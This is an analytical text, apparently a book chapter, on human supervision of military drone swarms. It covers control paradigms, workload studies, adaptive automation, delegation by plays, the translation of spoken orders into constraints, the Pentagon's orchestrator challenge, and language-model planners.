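An operator's workload can grow more slowly than the number of drones if the operator doesn't have to give each drone orders. In vehicle-based control, the operator assigns each drone its tasks. In task-based control, the operator lists the tasks and the drones divide them among themselves, for example with the auctions described earlier. If the valley mission has four tasks, vehicle-based control requires at least six assignments for six drones and 60 for 60 drones. With task-based control, the operator enters four tasks in both cases.

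Cummings, Bertucelli and colleagues (2014) compared task-based and vehicle-based control in *Task Versus Vehicle-Based Control Paradigms in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervision*. Task-based control gave significantly better overall performance and held up better when the workload increased. Even very little video game experience helped.

This seems to conflict with the max-sum experiment, where automatic assignment did not help people find more targets. But those participants worked in pairs and had only six drones. Task-based control probably matters more when one person is busy or the group is large.

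Sixty drones may need only four orders, but they can still send 60 video streams, and a person or software has to identify what is in them. The 2014 paper also recommends that operators be able to take control at a lower level when they need to, without losing performance. That turned out to be difficult with a large group of drones in the field.

### One commander and about 100 robots

DARPA's OFFSET programme tested large groups of real vehicles in six field exercises at US Army urban training sites. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) answer "Yes!" to the question in their title, *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* They measured the workload of one team's commanders during the last exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021. The commander wore a virtual reality headset, saw a three-dimensional model of the site, and sent small drones and ground robots to gather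 intelligence and find a high-value target.

Two people took turns as commander, and the researchers collected data in 12 shifts. Sensors recorded heart rate, breathing, posture, speech and background noise. An algorithm turned the readings into a workload score every five seconds, and a score of 60 or more counted as overload. Of the 12,181 usable scores, 377 (about 3%) showed overload, which is roughly half an hour out of 17 hours.

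Several problems make this figure less certain than it looks:

- The commander could not wear an eye tracker with the headset, so the researchers used a fixed average for visual workload, taken from a model of a different task. Watching the display is a large part of the job, but a moment when there was too much to see could not raise the score.
- The noise meter kept failing, and the researchers filled the gaps with random values based on the readings they had.
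- Stress raises heart rate and breathing as well as work does, which probably made some scores too high.
- Both commanders had helped develop the system and had been on the project since 2017. Ordinary soldiers would probably find it harder.

In the three shifts that Adams and colleagues describe in detail, a single commander's total passed 100 vehicles only when it included simulated ones. In one of these shifts, the commander deployed 103 different vehicles, counted over a long period rather than at one moment, but only 91 physical ones were available. The last shift had 140 physical robots in the launch area, but it had two commanders.

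The changes in workload are more informative than the average because they show that group size was only one of the things that made the work hard, and perhaps not the main one. The longest overload lasted 4 minutes and 15 seconds, while the radio network was failing and the team was restarting its software with 30 simulated vehicles. Later in the same shift, the same commander had more than 100 simulated vehicles at work, and the workload scores mostly stayed in the normal range. The highest share of overload that the paper reports for a single period was 16% of scores, during 35 minutes when distinguished visitors were watching and the team had to keep as many robots moving as possible. The share fell to 5% afterwards.

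The commander made only some of the eight decisions:

| Decision | Who made it at Fort Campbell |
|---|---|
| 1. Goal | DARPA's scenario and the briefing before each mission |
| 2. Tasks | A plan written in advance, with additions by the commander, often on a teammate's instructions |
| 3. Priorities | Mostly the plan and the team, with the commander choosing when to start each phase |
| 4. Assignment | Usually software, sometimes the commander |
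| 5. Schedule | The plan and the commander, with automatic replacement of drones low on battery |
| 6. Routes | Software on each vehicle |
| 7. Identification | Software that read printed tags |
| 8. Use of a weapon | No real weapons. Bluetooth signals stood in for them, and recognising a tag could trigger a response automatically |

The printed tags made the seventh decision far easier than it would be in war. They stood in for hostile people, civilians and bombs, and a vehicle that read a tag correctly could look up what it represented, so nobody had to decide whether a blurred shape was a tractor or an army truck. Adams and colleagues accept that less reliable recognition could raise the commander's workload, and expect that even a few live video feeds would do so. The team had tried such feeds in earlier exercises and found them little use outdoors, because the images were poor and the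 vehicles often lost contact.

The commanders' comments support control by task. Their workload rose when they had to pick vehicles one by one, and one commander described being "stuck in the mud" and unable to attend to anything at a higher level. This happened when the allocator mixed real and simulated drones, and a commander had to select only simulated ones by hand because launching a real one by mistake could have endangered people on the ground. An operator may therefore be able to supervise 100 vehicles while the allocator works but far fewer when it doesn't, so the fallback has to be designed for the smaller number.

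Other people shared the work too. Safety spotters watched the vehicles, a team member ran the software that passed on orders, and others changed batteries, which lasted only 10 to 20 minutes in most of the drones. The same title can describe quite different work, even within one programme. Another OFFSET team divided its human work into five roles, and according to *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), its "swarm commander" set objectives and changed the plan, while the operator directly commanded the robots.

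The number of drones also changes during a mission as some fail, land or join. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (2026) reports two studies in which a total of 34 participants monitored simulated groups of different sizes. Small changes in size hardly affected their performance, but their perceived workload stayed high after a small decrease. Large changes in either direction reduced this carry-over. Taking one or two drones away from a struggling operator may therefore help less than expected, at least at first.

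### What the claims of 2025 and 2026 count

Armed forces and companies now often describe their systems by how many drones one person can control, or promise that one operator can control a mixed fleet, as in the Pentagon's orchestrator programme. "Control" can mean launching drones, monitoring them or making decisions about them, and the number one person can handle differs greatly between these tasks.

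Launching is the easiest step to scale up, because one command can start any number of drones if software plans their routes. But one person may not be able to handle what follows a large launch. Several operators received the footage from Sweden's ten quadcopters. In Ukraine's cargo system, the group in the air could be much larger, but the operator flies the final minutes by hand, so perhaps only one drone per operator can arrive at a time.

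The work of monitoring drones depends on how much they send back and how often they fail. At 15 seconds each, checking the 37 images from a typical *UAV-SwarmAgent* mission would take over nine minutes. The figure of about seven drones from the 2025 experiment with an advising program was the participants' own estimate, so it is better evidence of their confidence than of how many drones they could supervise.

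Decisions put the firmest limit on the ratio if a person really has to make them. Suppose each decision takes 30 seconds and the operator should be busy no more than 70% of the time. That leaves 2,520 seconds an hour, or 84 decisions, and the number of drones follows from how often each one needs a decision:

| Human decisions per drone | Most drones per operator |
|---|---|
| 12 an hour | 7 |
| 2 an hour | 42 |
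| 1 every two hours | 168 |

These are upper limits, since they leave the operator no time for anything else and assume that decisions do not arrive in clusters. The operator is equally busy in all three rows. If software made most of the decisions, a manufacturer could multiply its advertised ratio by 24 even though the operator was no more capable.

The largest recent figure among these examples comes from the company behind *GURU*, whose software coordinates simulated teams of 200 aircraft. A person sets the intent and limits, approves consequential actions and can override the system. The figure does not show how many aircraft one person could supervise. If each approval took 15 seconds, a single operator could handle at most 240 an hour, or just over one per aircraft. That might be plenty for a quiet patrol, but in a fight it would be enough only if very few actions counted as consequential.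 The definition of "consequential" therefore matters more than how many aircraft the software can coordinate.

In a US trial in 2026, one operator commanded three types of armed drone. The operator could have chosen each target, approved targets that the software proposed, or only started the mission, and the ratio of drones to operators would be the same in each case. A ratio therefore means little without a list of the decisions left to the person. At Fort Campbell, for example, one commander supervised about 100 real and simulated vehicles, but software chose most of the vehicles and read printed tags, and a teammate often chose the tasks.

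## Moving authority between people and software during a mission

The decisions left to the operator can change during a mission. While the valley is quiet, an operator may want to choose every search area and approve every assignment. Once vehicles appear at both crossings, the same operator may want the allocator to take over the assignments. Saget, Legras and Coppin (2008), in *Cooperative Interface for a Swarm of UAVs*, point out that such a system divides two kinds of authority between the operator and the software: authority over the task, which depends on the current mode, such as approval or veto, and the right to choose that mode. If the software can switch itself from approval to veto, the operator has less authority than the settings at take-off suggest.

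### Who can make the change

*Mixed Initiative Systems for Human-Swarm Interaction* (Hussein and Abbass, 2018) distinguishes three kinds of control. Under adaptable control, only the person can change the division of work. Under adaptive control, the software changes it. Under mixed-initiative control, either can.

In adaptable control, the operator decides when to switch. Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2019) report in *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots* that people in their earlier work with a ground robot switched between manual and autonomous driving because they preferred one of the two, the situation called for it, or the robot was doing badly. The operator hands over authority with a command, such as a menu choice that lets the allocator assign drones without approval, and takes it back the same way, so neither switch comes as a surprise. But an operator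 who handed over the assignments during a crisis at one crossing may forget to take them back.

Adaptive control replaces that judgement with a measurement. Ruff and Calhoun (2013), in *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles*, list critical events, the operator's performance, readings from the operator's body and models of the operator's thinking as possible triggers. Events are the simplest. Saget and colleagues planned to estimate the workload of someone supervising a dozen patrol drones over an airbase from the commands and alarms of the last few minutes. No commands and no alarms would mean a routine patrol, and several alarms an intrusion. (They intended to use the estimate to adjust how much work the interface gave the operator, and had not yet tested it.)

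Readings from an operator's body can also work as triggers for automation. Hussein and Abbass describe a study of air traffic control in which automation triggered by workload kept controllers from having far too much or far too little to do. In another study, participants found the task easier and thought they performed better when brain-wave readings alone triggered the automation than when the software also used signs of task complexity.

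Software can easily take over more of a task by raising its own level of automation, but it is much harder to design the return of that work to a person. In an experiment that Ruff and Calhoun describe, the software adjusted its share of the image analysis according to the operator's performance, but it increased its share more often than it reduced it. They explain that the automation itself improves people's performance at a high level, which made the threshold for reducing it hard to meet. The researchers then made the criteria for a reduction easier to meet than those for an increase, which helped keep people at lower levels of automation, where complacency is less likely.

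The operator may also get a task back without knowing what has happened to it. Suppose the allocator has run the watch on the south crossing for ten minutes and returns it with one drone low on battery and another following a suspected truck. The operator has to work out the situation before deciding anything. Hussein and Abbass say that the problems of how to hand tasks back and how to design an interface that helps people catch up are still unsolved. A short list of what changed in those ten minutes would be an obvious start.

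Mixed-initiative control also needs a rule for when the operator and the software disagree. Chiou and colleagues let both the operator and the software switch a ground robot between manual and autonomous driving. The software decided when to switch using a running measure of the robot's performance. In simulation, navigation was better, operators did better at a second mental task, and their workload was lower than when only the operator could switch. With a real robot, the operator and the software came into conflict over control.

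The same could easily happen in the valley. An operator parks a drone beside the farm track to wait for vehicles, the software detects no progress and reassigns it, and the operator calls it back. A minimum period in which the software cannot reverse the operator's choice would prevent the worst of this back-and-forth. Hussein and Abbass mention a stricter option, in which the software may make changes only under severe time pressure and the operator makes them otherwise.

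### Delegation by plays and constraints

An operator can also hand over part of a task by choosing how detailed an order to give. Miller and Parasuraman, in *Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation*, base their Playbook design on a sports team, where a coach calls a play by name and trained players work out the rest. In Playbook, the operator and the software share a model that breaks each task into smaller ones, so the operator can give an order at any level of it.

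Miller, in *Delegation Architectures*, lists five kinds of instruction that an operator can combine:

- a goal, meaning a state of the world to bring about
- a plan, meaning a series of actions to carry out
- a prohibition, meaning actions or states to avoid
- a stipulation, meaning actions or states that the plan must include
- a policy, meaning a set of values for weighing one outcome against another, much like an objective function

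If the software cannot follow one of the first four, it must report this. An early prototype for planning missions with armed drones handled only plans and stipulations, but it could produce a workable plan for several aircraft from as few as five selections. The operator could hand over the plan at that point or go on to specify the formation, the waypoints and the individual aircraft.

In Miller (2005), *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation*, the example is a flight over a target to take an image. The operator can order it as a single task, as a few subtasks such as "get airborne" and "fly to the target", or as a list of waypoints. A similar order for the north crossing might look like this:

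| Degree of detail | The order | What the software still chooses | If the chosen drone fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare goal | Find out by dawn whether vehicles are using the north crossing | Any of six drones, the sensor, the time, the route and the number of visits | It sends any other suitable drone |
| Play with constraints | Photograph the crossing with a thermal camera between 4 and 5 a.m., and stay south of the road | Either of two drones, the exact time and the route | It sends the other thermal drone |
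| Full sequence | Drone 2 takes off at 4.10, flies through three given waypoints, takes a thermal image and returns | How to fly each leg | It reports that it cannot carry out the order |

The bare goal is the quickest to give and remains usable after the most failures. It also allows the most plans that meet the order but miss its purpose, such as a single pass at 2 a.m. when the vehicles move at 4 a.m. The full sequence rules that out, but the operator has to do the planning, and redo it if drone 2 breaks down. For a reconnaissance task, the middle row is probably the best default because it fixes the two things the operator knows (the likely hour and the need for a thermal camera) and little else.

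Doherty and Heintz, in *A Delegation-Based Cooperative Robotic Framework*, give the same idea a formal definition. A task is a pair τ = (α, φ), where α is a plan and φ is the goal it serves, and an act of delegation has the form:

Delegate(A, B, τ, constraints)

A is whoever gives the order and B is whoever carries it out. The drone can use much of its autonomy when it is given a goal, no plan and few constraints, but little when it is given a fixed sequence of actions with many constraints.

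The constraints also show whether a drone can do the job at all. Suppose the operator wants a drone to set off after 4 a.m., watch the crossing for 40 minutes and finish by 5 a.m. If the flight lasts from t₁ to t₂ and the watch from t₃ to t₄, the times must satisfy:

4.00 ≤ t₁ < t₂ ≤ t₃ < t₄ ≤ 5.00

A drone that needs 25 minutes to get there would need 65 minutes in total, so no schedule fits and it cannot take the task. The software then looks for a closer drone. If there is none, the operator finds out before take-off and can allow more time. In this framework, a drone could also delegate a task to the operator, such as identifying a blurred shape.

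Giving more detailed instructions is only one way to limit the software's freedom. Miller's 2005 paper also varies which resources the software may use and how far it may act without asking, the latter on a scale of seven categories from full authority to none. A company's software might use the company's own drone freely but need permission to use one that belongs to the battalion. Software given only a goal can therefore work out the whole plan and still need approval before any drone moves.

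Short orders rely on unstated rules. Miller (2014), in *Trust and Delegation*, observes that a human subordinate would query an order likely to end in the subordinate's own destruction, while software does so only if somebody has given it a rule for such cases. Many drones already have a few defaults of this kind, such as returning to a set point when the control link drops. Miller recommends connecting these defaults to the plays, so that the software warns the operator before starting a play that would run a drone down to its minimum fuel. Without such a warning, the operator may not learn that the play conflicts with a default until the drone turns back partway through its watch.

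### What the Air Force experiments measured

The US Air Force has studied these questions with a simulator called ALOA. *Adaptive Levels of Autonomy (ALOA) for UAV Supervisory Control* (2005) describes the original design, in which allocation, route planning, imagery analysis and weapon control can each be set separately to manual, fully automatic or a level in between. The measured results come from later experiments, which Ruff and Calhoun summarise.

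In one study, new imaging tasks appeared during the mission. The operator first assigned them to drones and then rerouted the drones, and each step had either a low or a high level of automation. People finished both steps faster when the levels matched. In a follow-up with a heavier workload, matching levels again gave better results on several tasks. The follow-up also provided evidence of mode errors, in which people act on a false belief about what the software is set to do.

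This complicates the advice to give every decision its own level. The problem arose between two steps that operators did in sequence, so assignment and routing should perhaps share a level in the valley too. This does not mean that decisions about weapons should have the same level as routes, and none of these experiments, as Ruff and Calhoun describe them, varied the level for weapons. But a system that requires approval for some plans and not others has to make the difference very obvious on the screen.

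High automation also caused problems. In the first ALOA experiment, people took longer on routes at the high automation level because they spent time checking an imperfect planner. In a later experiment, some people seem to have stopped checking and missed a routing error that came after a series of good routes.

The researchers then let the level of automation change during the mission. The software adjusted its share of the image analysis to the operator's performance on five kinds of task. Operators did better at image analysis and other tasks than with a fixed level, and they preferred the adaptive version. The version that gave work back to them more readily improved both the speed and accuracy of their image analysis.

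However, measuring performance may have contributed little. A further experiment with 24 people compared changes based on performance with changes based only on time, and found no significant difference in performance. Perhaps any change in the level keeps people alert. This remains uncertain because the groups were small and the performance-based group had significantly more changes. Ruff and Calhoun recommend pairing participants, so that one person's level changes according to performance and the partner's level changes at the same times, whatever the partner's own performance.

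Another experiment compared adaptive with adaptable control. When participants set the level themselves, they were slightly slower at image analysis but slightly better at noticing unexpected changes in a separate task. Highly extraverted participants tended to choose veto mode, and less extraverted participants tended to choose approval. If an armed force lets operators choose the mode, its safeguards may therefore vary from shift to shift because of the operators' personalities rather than the mission.

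The later IMPACT control station is built around plays. When the operator calls a play to watch a building, one program recommends a vehicle based on travel time, fuel and other factors, a second plans a route around no-fly zones, and a third alerts the operator if the vehicle will arrive late (Frost, Ruff and Behymer, 2022, *Lessons Learned and Future Direction of a Teaming Interface*). Draper, Calhoun and colleagues (2017) report in *Intelligent Multi-Unmanned Vehicle Planner with Adaptive Collaborative/Control Technologies (Impact)* that their evaluation indicated one operator could effectively manage a dozen simulated vehicles defending a base.

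Frost and colleagues give figures for only one part of the station, a display of who is responsible for which task. Twenty-four participants, half with a human teammate and half with a software one, rated features such as its icons and the order of its tasks between 4.0 and 4.5 out of 5. However, they wanted to see how the work was divided without opening each task. The ratings show that participants liked the display, but not that it helped them defend the base better.

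### The STAR-SKY pilot study

A more recent testbed, STAR-SKY, simulates a Rafale fighter with a person in the pilot's seat, so it bears only indirectly on groups of drones. *Adaptive Autonomy in the Air Force* (Paul, Durrmeyer and colleagues, 2026) compared flying without help, with an autopilot that the participant could switch on, and with an AI that recommended taking over altitude and heading. The participant could accept or reject each recommendation.

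| Average result | No help | Autopilot | AI recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall performance | 64% | 81% | 89% |
| Missed strikes | 33% | 12.5% | 8% |
| Workload, out of 20 | 14.4 | 13.4 | 12.6 |
| Alertness, out of 5 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 4.4 |

Paul and colleagues conclude that more autonomy improved performance and reduced mental load, but they had very little data. Nearly all the averages are multiples of one eighth, which suggests eight flights per condition, or four participants who each flew every condition twice. If each flight had three targets, participants missed 8 of 24 without help, 3 with the autopilot and 2 with the AI, so the AI's advantage over an ordinary autopilot would be one strike. The paper also lists the flights in the order no help, autopilot, AI, and then repeats that order. If participants flew them in that order, they used the AI last in each round, when they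 had the most practice.

The participants wore heart and brain sensors because the testbed is meant to help researchers adjust control to workload, fatigue and trust. Each flight kept the same condition throughout, so this comparison did not test such adjustment. It tested software that suggests a handover while a person decides, which is closer to adaptable control with prompts than to adaptive control. Paul and colleagues also envisage an AI that takes control directly when a person has no time to decide, but the pilot data do not show how well that would work.

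### Objections and replies

Critics of adaptable control argue that it gives people another job when they are busiest. Suppose an operator takes 20 seconds to switch to automatic assignment and another 20 to switch back, and saves a 15-second review of each plan in between. The operator gains time only if at least three plans arrive before the switch back, so approving plans by hand would be quicker in a short burst of events.

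The best test of this objection comes from three experiments in which people directed simulated robots in a game of capture the flag. Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues (2005), in *A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision*, found that a simple form of Playbook helped people win more often and faster against an opponent who switched unpredictably between attack and defence. People did best when they could use both plays and manual waypoints, though their workload rose slightly. But flexible interfaces helped more than restricted ones only when people directed four robots. With eight, flexibility made no difference, probably because choosing among many kinds of order took up the time that the plays saved.

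One response is to make delegation faster. Ruff and Calhoun report that people usually needed less than a minute to draw a drone's path ahead of time with a tool, and estimate that this would take 90% less attention than flying the same path by hand. Nobody measured that saving in a mission with several drones. Another response is to have the software suggest the switch, so that the operator only has to agree. STAR-SKY is a first test of this, with perhaps four people. Operators could also switch before the busy period if they can predict it.

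Adaptive control avoids the extra work, but it lets the software set how much authority the person has. If an operator started the mission in approval mode, plans could begin taking effect without approval at a critical moment because a sensor had registered a high heart rate. Better performance does not answer this objection, which is about who has the right to decide. The ALOA experiments also changed the automation level only for image analysis, where a wrong switch matters far less than it would for a weapon.

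The software could at least announce each change. The mode errors in ALOA suggest that this would matter a good deal, although it would give an already overloaded operator one more message. Hussein and Abbass still list how to inform people without confusing them as an open question. Mixed-initiative control has both problems to some extent, and the operator and the software may also struggle over the controls. It did better than operator-only switching in Chiou and colleagues' simulation, but that experiment used a single ground robot and did not include purely adaptive control.

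The most promising reply to the objection about authority is to agree on limits to automation before the mission. Miller's 2005 paper gives the example of a standing rule that a human must always approve the release of a weapon. Approval is then the highest level of automation for any task that includes a release, whatever the operator's workload. A commander could set a range of permitted levels for every decision in the valley. The allocator might switch between approval and full automation for camera drones, but always need approval to move the radio relay. The software would still choose the level during the mission, but only within a range a person had accepted in advance.

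These limits have drawbacks. The decisions that most need approval may all arrive together, and the software could then do nothing to relieve the operator. The commander also has to set the limits without knowing how the mission will go. None of the experiments described here compared adaptive control with and without such limits. A simple test would give two groups the same mission and the same trigger, limit the software's range of authority in one group, and count the bad plans that took effect and the times operators were wrong about which mode they were in.

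## How orders reach the drones and reports come back

Software can apply a commander's limits on automation, or any other part of an order, only if it receives them in a form it can use. Commanders mostly give orders in sentences, but an allocator needs tasks, times, boundaries and scores, so a person or a program has to translate the order. A mistake in translation can go uncorrected through every later step, because the allocator will optimize its plan for the mistranslated order.

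### One order, step by step

Suppose the operator with the six drones moves to another river and receives this order in the afternoon: "Watch the bridge until dusk, stay north of the river, keep one drone in reserve, report vehicles." An experienced soldier could start at once and fill the gaps with common sense. Software first has to turn each phrase into an entry in a record:

| Phrase | Entry in the record | What the phrase leaves open |
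|---|---|---|
| Watch the bridge | A task: one camera on the bridge at all times from 6 p.m. | Which bridge, if there are two. Whether a look every ten minutes would do |
| until dusk | An end time | Sunset (8.30 p.m.) or the end of twilight (9.05 p.m.) |
| stay north of the river | A line that no route may cross | Whether cameras may look south. Whether a failing drone may land there |
| keep one drone in reserve | A limit of five drones in use | Whether the reserve needs a thermal camera. Who can release it |
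| report vehicles | A message for each vehicle | Whether tractors count. Who gets the message, and how soon |

The first two entries give the allocator a task and its time window. The third removes every route that crosses the line, so the drones have to look at the bridge from an angle. The fourth adds a constraint to the formula. If yᵢ is 1 when the plan uses drone i at any time and 0 when it doesn't, then:

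Σᵢ yᵢ ≤ 5

The formula doesn't include the reporting rule, so the allocator would produce the same plan without the rule. An operator who looks only at the plan therefore cannot tell if the rule is missing.

The order also sets no priority between maintaining the watch and keeping the reserve. If a drone breaks down, the software can launch the reserve, or keep it on the ground and leave a gap in the watch. The software needs a rule for this choice, even though most people would assume that the reserve exists for this case.

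Next comes the feasibility check. Suppose each drone can fly for 40 minutes, takes five minutes to reach the bridge and five to return, and then recharges for an hour. One flight then gives 30 minutes of watching. If dusk means the end of twilight, the watch lasts 185 minutes and takes seven flights. Drones 1 to 4 have ordinary cameras, which stop being useful at sunset, so the thermal drones, 5 and 6, have to cover the last 35 minutes. With drone 4 in reserve, this schedule works:

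| Start of watch (p.m.) | 6.00 | 6.30 | 7.00 | 7.30 | 8.00 | 8.30 | 9.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone | 5 | 6 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 |

The thermal drones fly first, in daylight, so that they have time to recharge. A simpler planner might fill the slots one at a time and use the ordinary drones first. It would run out of them at 7.30, send a thermal drone instead, and leave the last five minutes uncovered. It would then wrongly report that nobody can carry out the order.

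The order doesn't specify whether the reserve must have a thermal camera or exactly when dusk is, and these two small ambiguities decide whether the commander gets a plan or a refusal. If the reserve must have a thermal camera, the order is impossible, because the one remaining thermal drone cannot watch for 35 minutes. If dusk means sunset, the same order is easy.

Before the drones leave, the operator should get a readback, which is a statement of how the software interpreted the order. Pilots repeat clearances to air traffic controllers for a similar reason. A useful readback would give the end time as 9.05 p.m., because repeating "until dusk" would show only that the software received the words correctly. It would also draw the boundary on the map, name drone 4 as the reserve, state who will receive reports, and mark which of these details came from the order and which are defaults.

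Software can check part of this by itself, by confirming that every phrase in the order matches at least one entry in the record and that every entry matches a phrase or a listed default. This would catch a translation that dropped "stay north of the river", but it would miss a constraint the commander left unstated because they assumed everyone knew it, such as avoiding a village on the north bank.

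Longer orders need more care because software has more phrases to translate. Even if it translates each phrase correctly 98% of the time, about one in ten orders with five phrases would contain a mistake, assuming the errors are independent.

Finally, the log should keep the original words (with the sound recording, if they were spoken), the record, the map and software versions, the plan, the readback, the name of whoever approved the plan, and the time of approval. If a drone turned up south of the river, an investigator with only the final plan could not tell whether the software transcribed the order wrongly, drew the line in the wrong place or planned a bad route, or whether wind blew the drone across.

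### The Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator challenge

The Pentagon wants companies to build software that does most of this for many kinds of vehicle. On 13 January 2026 it opened a competition with up to $100 million in awards. The Defense Innovation Unit, which works with commercial technology companies, runs it with the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, according to the unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026). Orders to the software can come by voice, text or touch. The group's director, Lt. Gen. Frank Donovan, asked for "plain language that expresses desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities". The bridge order gives effects, constraints and timing but no priorities, and real orders will often have similar gaps.

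Earlier military trials avoided much of this difficulty. Defense One's *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge* reports that the Navy's SWARM trials used about a dozen boats in very simple manoeuvres, and that its LOCUST trials used choreographed manoeuvres. The new software has to direct different drones from different makers. NextGen Defense reports that companies must supply only software, which must work with existing military vehicles after minimal modification.

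Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* quotes sample orders from the guidance for companies. A simple one is "place crafts 1-5 in echelon left". Another tells the vehicles to hold position, save their batteries and "wait for further tasking unless a threat crosses Line Bravo". This is much harder because the software has to decide what counts as a threat, and the order doesn't state what the vehicles should do once one has crossed. They could follow it, report it, withdraw or attack it. A sensible system would ask about this before the vehicles leave, while the operator can still answer.

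Afterwards the drones may be unable to contact the operator. The guidance requires the software to work when the connection is intermittent, and the software may eventually have to run without cloud access. The guidance also requires a realistic picture of communications and of what the vehicles are doing on their own, "preventing false assumptions of control".

Suppose the operator at the bridge orders every drone home, but the link to drone 2 dropped four minutes earlier. If the screen shows drone 2 at its last known position with the label "returning", the operator will believe the order worked. By then, a drone flying at six metres per second could be 1.4 kilometres from that position. The screen should show separately whether the station has sent the order and whether the drone has received it, accepted it, and begun to act on it. It should also show how old each position is.

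A drone can follow an order to fly "until 9.05 p.m." without a link, but an order to fly "until I call you back" leaves it in the air until the battery runs low if the call never arrives. Software could flag orders that have no set end time and prompt for one.

The guidance gave selected companies only ten days to prepare for the first sprint, or round of testing, and a company that fails a sprint is eliminated. The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms* describes five phases over six months, from software development to real-world tests. The Pentagon says later phases also include finding targets and eventually engaging them. SpaceX and xAI are reportedly collaborating on the whole project. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026) reports that Anthropic also submitted a proposal.

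OpenAI takes part through partner companies, in a narrower role. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026) cites two unnamed people who said its technology would only translate commanders' voice commands into digital instructions, and would not operate the swarm, integrate weapons or have authority over targets. Several defence officials wanted a similar limit for all generative AI in the project, according to The Decoder.

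This limit would keep a language model away from the flight controls and the weapons. But the bridge order shows that translation involves decisions. Turning "dusk" into a time and "vehicles" into a list of types sets part of the mission, and in an order about threats the same step could define a target. The limit therefore protects human authority only if a person sees the translation and can correct it. Donovan's requirement that the human "always maintains a clear understanding of what the system is doing and why" seems to call for such a check.

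An unsigned article by AI Spectrum India adds that the software must choose suitable actions from "platform playbooks" and produce robust logs for oversight and review. A playbook would limit the model to actions that somebody has already defined for that type of vehicle, much like the plays in Miller's design, and the logs would let reviewers trace where an error entered.

In November 2026, more than nine months after the launch, the Department of War had still not published any results. In its 19 November announcement, relayed by Newsroom America, the department described what the evaluation had focused on and promised the results once the challenge was complete. The most useful figures would be the share of orders that the software translated with a wrong or missing constraint and the share of those errors that operators caught, neither of which a film of drones obeying a spoken command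 would show.

### Language models as planners

Research systems can already turn a sentence into a plan. *UAV-SwarmAgent* uses two layers of software. On the ground, a language model chooses the places to inspect by writing short programs and running them in a sandbox, an isolated part of the computer, and a vision-language model marks the places on an older aerial map. A building gets one point at its centre, while a forest or lake gets evenly spread points, because a drone sent only to the middle of a lake wouldn't survey the rest of it. The software discards an answer as fabricated if it shows several buildings evenly spaced in a line.

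The second layer checks camera frames for each drone. A small vision model examines one frame for every 16 metres of flight, estimates the probability that it shows the incident, and reports the frame if the probability passes a threshold. The developers tried three commercial language models, from Google, OpenAI and Alibaba, in four scenarios with three simulated drones:

| Scenario | Missions that found the incident | Typical share of reported frames that showed it |
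|---|---|---|
| House fire | 86 of 90 | 68% |
| Wildfire | 15 of 15 | 57% |
| Vehicle collision | 11 of 15 | 74% |
| Oil spill | 15 of 15 | 95% |

The choice of model made little difference. The three systems succeeded in 41, 44 and 42 of 45 missions, and their median times for planning and image analysis combined were between 135 and 180 seconds.

These results show that current models can turn a short request into a workable search, but little about how well they handle orders. Every mission in a scenario began with the same sentence. The published example, the request about a possible house fire, contains no boundary, reserve or end time. No human operators took part, so nobody varied the wording, forgot a constraint or had to notice a bad translation. The developers also chose their thresholds on the test maps, so performance in a new place would probably be somewhat worse.

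One result could improve the readback. The flight time in seconds for N drones roughly followed this rule:

T(N) ≈ 332 + 174 / N

The first number is mostly the time spent flying to the area and back, which every drone has to do. The second is the time spent on work that the drones can share. One drone took 505 seconds and five took 363. Adding a second drone gave half of the largest saving possible from adding drones. The developers suggest showing the operator such a forecast before launch. This could also help the operator notice a mistranslation, since a forecast of 20 minutes for a job that normally takes seven would be a good reason to check the map again.

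*GURU* gives the language model a smaller role. The model helps people review evidence and translates their intent into what the developers call a Common Internal Language. Each entry in this language has a fixed type and unit, so a distance in metres cannot be mistaken for one in feet. Three layers of other software plan ahead, turn the plan into specific actions, and carry them out. Before any consequential action, a rules engine checks it against hard limits, and a validated method makes the final decision. Depending on the task, that method could be a physics simulation or an established collision-avoidance algorithm.

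This design resembles the older Simplex architecture in control engineering, in which a capable but unproven controller runs the machine while it is well inside its safe limits, and a simple, proven controller takes over when it gets close to them. A drone could do the same at the river, following the language model's plan until it comes within, say, 50 metres of the line, when a basic program takes over and turns it back.

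The published results for *GURU* come mainly from other fields. In simulations of airflow around aircraft, the full workflow raised the share of runs that reached a stable solution from under 1% to 74%, over 100 new aircraft shapes. Better retrieval of information and specialised models raised the success rate at operating ParaView, a program that displays simulation results, from 55% to 75%. The developers regard airflow and space operations as their strongest evidence, and the simulated teams of 200 aircraft as a test of whether the design carries over to another field. These figures measure how well the software performs, not how often an operator would spot a wrong constraint.

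### Free generation or formal checks

A language model that writes the whole plan can handle orders that no programmer foresaw. But it can change something without notice, as happened in the *UAV-SwarmAgent* prototype when one model rescaled the coordinates. To guard against this, developers can have a second language model review the plan, or they can check the plan against formal rules.

A second model helps less if it tends to make the same mistakes as the first. Suppose the first model gets 2% of phrases wrong and the reviewer catches 90% of errors. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 0.2% of phrases stay wrong. If the reviewer cannot detect half of the first model's errors and catches 90% of the rest, 1.1% stay wrong. *GURU* raises this objection to ordinary language-model systems, where the reviewer often comes from the same line of training as the planner. Formal rules fail in different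 ways from a language model, so they are probably the better second check.

A constraint works differently from a score. If the objective function subtracts 5 points for crossing the river and adds 8 for a closer view of the bridge, the allocator will send a drone across, because crossing gains 3 points overall. A rules engine with a veto blocks the crossing however valuable the view is. Software that translates "stay north of the river" must encode the order as either a penalty or a veto, and the readback should show which. "Try to stay north" would reasonably be a penalty.

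A rules engine can enforce only the rules it receives, though:

| Error | Rule check | Readback on a map |
|---|---|---|
| The route crosses the recorded boundary | Catches it | Catches it if the operator looks closely |
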